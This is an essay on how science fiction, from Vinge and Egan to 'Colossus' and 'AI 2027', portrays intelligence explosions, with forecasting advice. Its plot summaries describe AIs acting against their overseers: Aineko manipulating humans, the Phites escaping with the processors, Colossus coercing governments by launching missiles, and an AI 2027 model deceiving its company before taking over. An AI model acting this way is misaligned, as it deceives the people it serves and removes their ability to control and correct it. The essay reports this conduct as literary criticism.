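An author can't write the thoughts of a character more intelligent than the author, or work out what a world full of such characters would be like. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge illustrated the difficulty by saying that Mark Twain could understand the twenty-first century after a day or two of explanation, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1983 magazine piece in which Vinge wrote that the singularity already troubled some science-fiction writers. He thought they had to put a nuclear war between the present and any world more than a century ahead to keep that world intelligible.

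Campbell exaggerated the first difficulty. Readers accept Sherlock Holmes as cleverer than Arthur Conan Doyle because Doyle knew the solution in advance and could spend days on a deduction that Holmes makes in seconds. Authors can fake speed this way and fake knowledge by looking things up, so they can write a mind like ours that runs much faster. But they can't fake ideas that nobody has had. A novelist in 1998 could write that a machine had proved the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't include the proof, because nobody had found one.

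A writer can also describe what superior thought feels like without reproducing it. Daniel Keyes wrote "Flowers for Algernon" (1959) as the diary of a man whose intelligence rises far above his doctors' and then falls again, and the diary's spelling and grammar change with his intelligence. "Understand" (1991), by Ted Chiang, who much later wrote an essay arguing that computers won't make themselves smarter, is narrated by a man who keeps getting more intelligent until he has to fight someone like him. Both are roughly the story Campbell said nobody could write. They work partly because the reader knows the narrator before he changes, or at least knows what an ordinary person wants.

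The second difficulty matters only to writers who care about getting the future right, not to satirists, who can make it up. Vinge was thinking of "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to extrapolate real technology.

A sudden explosion also makes a plot difficult, because a plot needs somebody who wants something and has trouble getting it. If a machine can do anything within days, neither it nor anyone else has that trouble.

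### Ways round it

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them far from the plot, and he invented some of the best tricks himself.

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge skips the Singularity itself. The characters have travelled forward in stasis fields, inside which no time passes, and they come out to find everybody else gone. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* compares this Earth to an abandoned playground. In the main plot, someone murders a woman by leaving her outside stasis when the rest of the group jumps ahead, so that she lives out her life alone. The survivors also argue about whether humanity became something greater or was killed. Vinge does show the approach to the Singularity, by giving far better machines to people who left Earth only a few years later than others. The disadvantage of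 skipping the event is that it hardly affects the murder plot, which would work just as well if a plague had emptied the planet.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), physics forbids superhuman minds in most of the places where the story happens. Vinge divides the galaxy into zones. Even human intelligence is impossible near the centre. Earth is in a slow region further out, ships can travel faster than light beyond that, and minds can become godlike only at the outer edge. Human researchers working near that edge wake an ancient and malign intelligence, and the survivors flee inwards, where it is weaker. Distance therefore gives the characters some protection and leaves them something to do. Vinge told Lightspeed that the zones rest on a "magical assumption". They also let him put several kinds of science fiction into one universe without needing a long history of improving technology.

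Roger Williams, a programmer in New Orleans, gave the machine a loophole in physics instead. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and put online in 2002, a supercomputer studies a quantum quirk in its own processors and learns to alter reality. Williams explains in *Technical Background* that he made this possible by assuming the universe is itself a big computer. With this loophole, Kelly's objection that a fast mind has to wait for experiments and factories no longer applies. The loophole also removes nearly every obstacle a plot could use, so Williams draws the conflict from the machine's own rules. The machine may not let a human come to harm, so people who want to die can't. The jacket copy lists things missing from this best possible future, such as war, sickness and fear, and ends "...and nothing to do".

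Charles Stross tells *Accelerando* (2005) largely through people whom the fastest minds have left behind. Its three parts, "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity", follow one family from the 2010s through most of the century. By the later chapters, machines have taken Mercury apart to build solar-powered computers. About two billion mostly unmodified humans live in the wreckage on Earth and mistake the acceleration for a collapse. Stross writes that from outside "it isn't really possible to know what's going on inside", because far more calculation happens there than any observer could receive. This limit on bandwidth gives the story a reason to leave out what Stross himself could not know. Vinge thought the novel was probably the most courageous attempt to walk through the Singularity, though he recalled Stross saying that the 2070s chapters were no longer a serious claim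 about what it would be like.

The human point of view in *Accelerando* is also a trick. In a comment on *accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*, a forum post that praised the book's fairly hopeful future, Stross explained that the narrator is Aineko, the family's robot cat. Aineko is a superhuman AI that looks like a pet because that makes people easier to manipulate. The human survivors in the last chapter are simulations it runs for its own reasons, and most of humanity is dead by chapter 8. The poster had missed this, which suggests that Stross hid the superhuman narrator well.

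Greg Egan's *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008) is about the speeding-up itself. A billionaire called Daniel buys an enormously fast processor and tries to hire an AI researcher, Julie. She refuses, partly because she thinks AI is "a maze, not a highway" and speed alone leads nowhere. Daniel then uses the processor to evolve minds by trial and error in a simulated world of crab-like creatures called Phites. He starves hundreds of millions of their tribes until one learns to talk. *Aaron's Story Recommendation of the Week* (Aaron, 2009) calls the story a modern update of Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God", in which a scientist breeds fast-living creatures to invent things for him.

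The Phites soon think millions of times faster than Daniel, and Egan works out the consequences. They improve their own brains and adopt a language that a dozen extra linguists fail to decode in six months. Daniel gives them a miniature laboratory for experiments on the real world, and within a day they have caught up with human particle physics. But he can't give them astronomy, because the five minutes a telescope might need to turn would feel like over nine years to minds running at a million times human speed. They finally escape into a universe they have made, taking the processors with them and leaving Daniel badly burned. Daniel's engineers think the Phites were only forty or fifty years ahead of human science by then.

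All five devices keep the reader with the humans, at a distance from the machines, but in "Crystal Nights" people can watch much of the explosion while it happens. This works because Egan slows the explosion whenever he needs a conversation for the plot. Daniel can freeze the Phites' world, until he gets too impatient to do so.

### What the critics in the genre objected to

People who complain about singularity stories may mean that the premise is false, that too many writers have used it, or that it ends the story, and each complaint needs a different answer.

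SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* notes that Ken MacLeod's joke about "the Rapture for nerds" comes from a character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). In the novel, something like the Singularity has already happened. People who copied themselves into computers became immensely powerful around Jupiter and then went mad, and the heroine belongs to a force that guards everyone else against them. MacLeod mocks the hope of salvation but evidently thought runaway minds made a good enemy.

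In 2004 the novelist Geoff Ryman and students at the Clarion West writing workshop produced the Mundane manifesto. It asked science-fiction writers to give up faster-than-light travel, visiting aliens and parallel universes, and to write about Earth and the solar system using believable science. The signatories thought that dreams of escaping to other planets encouraged people to neglect this one. They were happy to have stories about robots and nanotechnology, so an intelligence explosion inside a data centre doesn't obviously break their rules. Vinge's zones and Williams's reality-altering computer do break them, so the manifesto's complaint about false premises applies more to the ways around the writer's problem than to the explosion itself.

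Stross (2011) did argue against the premise, in *Three arguments against the singularity*, after readers of *Accelerando* kept emailing him on the assumption that he believed in it. He admitted that he couldn't prove there would be no sudden takeoff, but thought it unlikely. He argued that human intelligence evolved to help a primate survive, and that nobody wants to pay for a machine with a primate's laziness, moods and private motives. He expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

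This was a good prediction of what companies would want to build, but a weaker argument against an explosion. One reader pointed out that Stross had considered only AI based on a human template. The leading models of 2026 prove theorems and write software without needing sleep, and companies direct them to do AI research. Self-improvement requires a system that can do this research, but it doesn't matter much whether the system wants to, so a very capable one could run an intelligence explosion at a company's request.

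By 2012 the idea was familiar enough for an anthology, *Digital Rapture*, which included "Crystal Nights", and for Stross and Cory Doctorow to publish a comic novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Some readers were surely tired of it by then. That is a good reason for an editor to reject a manuscript, but it is not evidence about whether the event will happen. Readers also got tired of nuclear war stories while the missiles were still in place.

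The complaint that an explosion ends the story matters more to a writer, but it is no better as evidence about whether one will happen. Thousands of plots depend on faster-than-light travel, which is almost certainly impossible. Stross uses it in a space opera he has been writing since 2015, which has no singularity. He calls faster-than-light travel a "necessary hand-wave", since otherwise all his characters would be stuck on one planet.

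### Plausible is not the same as probable

A story becomes easier to believe as the author adds convincing details, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely they were to do so and the Soviet Union to invade Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, about 0.5 percent compared with 0.1 percent, although a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break with or without one.

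Suppose a plot depends on eight developments, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before. A reader may find every step reasonable, but the chance of the whole sequence is

$$0.8^8 \approx 17\%$$

If an intelligence explosion could happen in a hundred mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.5 percent, the total probability would be 50 percent, even though each way would make an improbable story. Whether a particular plot is unlikely or gripping therefore has little bearing on whether a forecast is sound.

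In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised computing professionals to work out several credible scenarios rather than accept any single grand projection. The novelist Karl Schroeder gave similar advice in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (2011) and warned about the "default future", the one everybody assumes will happen. A set of stories can prepare people for surprises even if none of them comes true.

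Grout (2018), in *The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)*, treats futurists and science-fiction writers much alike. We can judge their reasoning now, but we have to wait to find out whether they were accurate. So a plot can be well justified even if it is unlikely to come true.

### Four tests for a plot

The objections to the sudden explosion suggest what a careful reader should look for in a story about one.

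- **What does the machine need besides thought?** It might need chips, electricity, a laboratory, money or people who do what it asks. Egan's Phites need a laboratory, and Daniel has to build it.
- **How long does each round take?** An author can choose any length, but should know what sets it, whether that is a training run or a new chip factory.
- **Who notices?** A project that uses billions of dollars' worth of equipment has employees, suppliers, rivals and a government.
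- **What can't it do?** The limit should hold when it would be convenient for the machine to break it.

Much older fiction fails the third test. In a 2023 letter quoted by Willison (2023), the computer scientist Donald Knuth remarked that, as far as he knew, not one novelist had realised that millions of people would be talking to slightly intelligent machines for almost nothing before a singularity. "Not one" is probably too harsh, since the first part of *Accelerando* is about a world filling up with software agents. But in many stories the first thinking machine arrives with no weaker ones before it. *Popular Science* complained that writers "leave the room" when a machine mind is born. In *True Names* (1981), for example, Vinge takes a few paragraphs at the end to explain that the villain began as a government security program and grew unnoticed for ten years.

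*Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, is a useful older example because it came out a year after Good's paper. In the novel, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles. The computer detects a Soviet counterpart, the two demand to be linked, and together they become far more intelligent. The table compares the plot with that of *AI 2027* and does not assess *AI 2027* as a forecast.

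| Test | *Colossus* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Needs besides thought | A link to the other machine, then a larger installation that people must build | Chips for experiments, electricity, and later factories and robots |
| Length of a round | Hours for the first, years for the second | Two to six months between models in 2027 |
| Who notices | The scientists who built it, almost at once | Chinese spies, company safety staff, a whistleblower, the president |
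| What it can't do | Build anything without human hands | At first, train its successor without the company's consent, and by the end of the darker version, very little |

*Colossus* works better than its age would suggest. The two machines begin by exchanging simple arithmetic and soon reach mathematics that nobody knows. *Popular Science* objected that the audience never learns what they tell each other, but their builders do see this start. When the governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until it is restored, which clearly shows how a mind without hands gets things done. The machines' limits also create the suspense. Forbin, the chief scientist, persuades Colossus that he needs privacy with a woman he pretends is his lover, and she carries messages for the resistance. The beginning is the weakest part, because Jones gives no good reason why a defence computer should become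 a genius by talking to another one, or why nobody had built a moderately clever machine first.

*AI 2027* is strongest on this point, because every system in it has a weaker predecessor that people already use. It also accounts for the need for equipment and gives numbers, though a reader can doubt them. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of the leading model think about 50 times as fast as people, which is as much thinking as 15 million people could do. They make research only about 50 times as fast, because the company doesn't have enough chips for all the experiments they would like to run. From January of that year, the company also shortens the wait between models by training its model every day instead of starting again.

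AI 2027 also tells the story from outside the machines, mostly through the people who have to decide what to do about them. This gives the plot its turning point, when a newspaper reveals that the company's best model may be deceiving it, and a small committee has to choose between slowing down and racing on. The story then splits into two endings, which partly follows Vinge's advice, although both endings follow from the same very fast 2027.

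The darker ending does worse on the fourth test. Once the AI can persuade nearly anybody and design nearly anything, nobody can oppose it. It still needs robots and factories, but people help build them, and after that the outcome is hardly in doubt. This may be a fair account of losing control, but it isn't very dramatic. The scenario describes 2027 almost month by month, then gives only a few pages to the years in which humanity loses everything.
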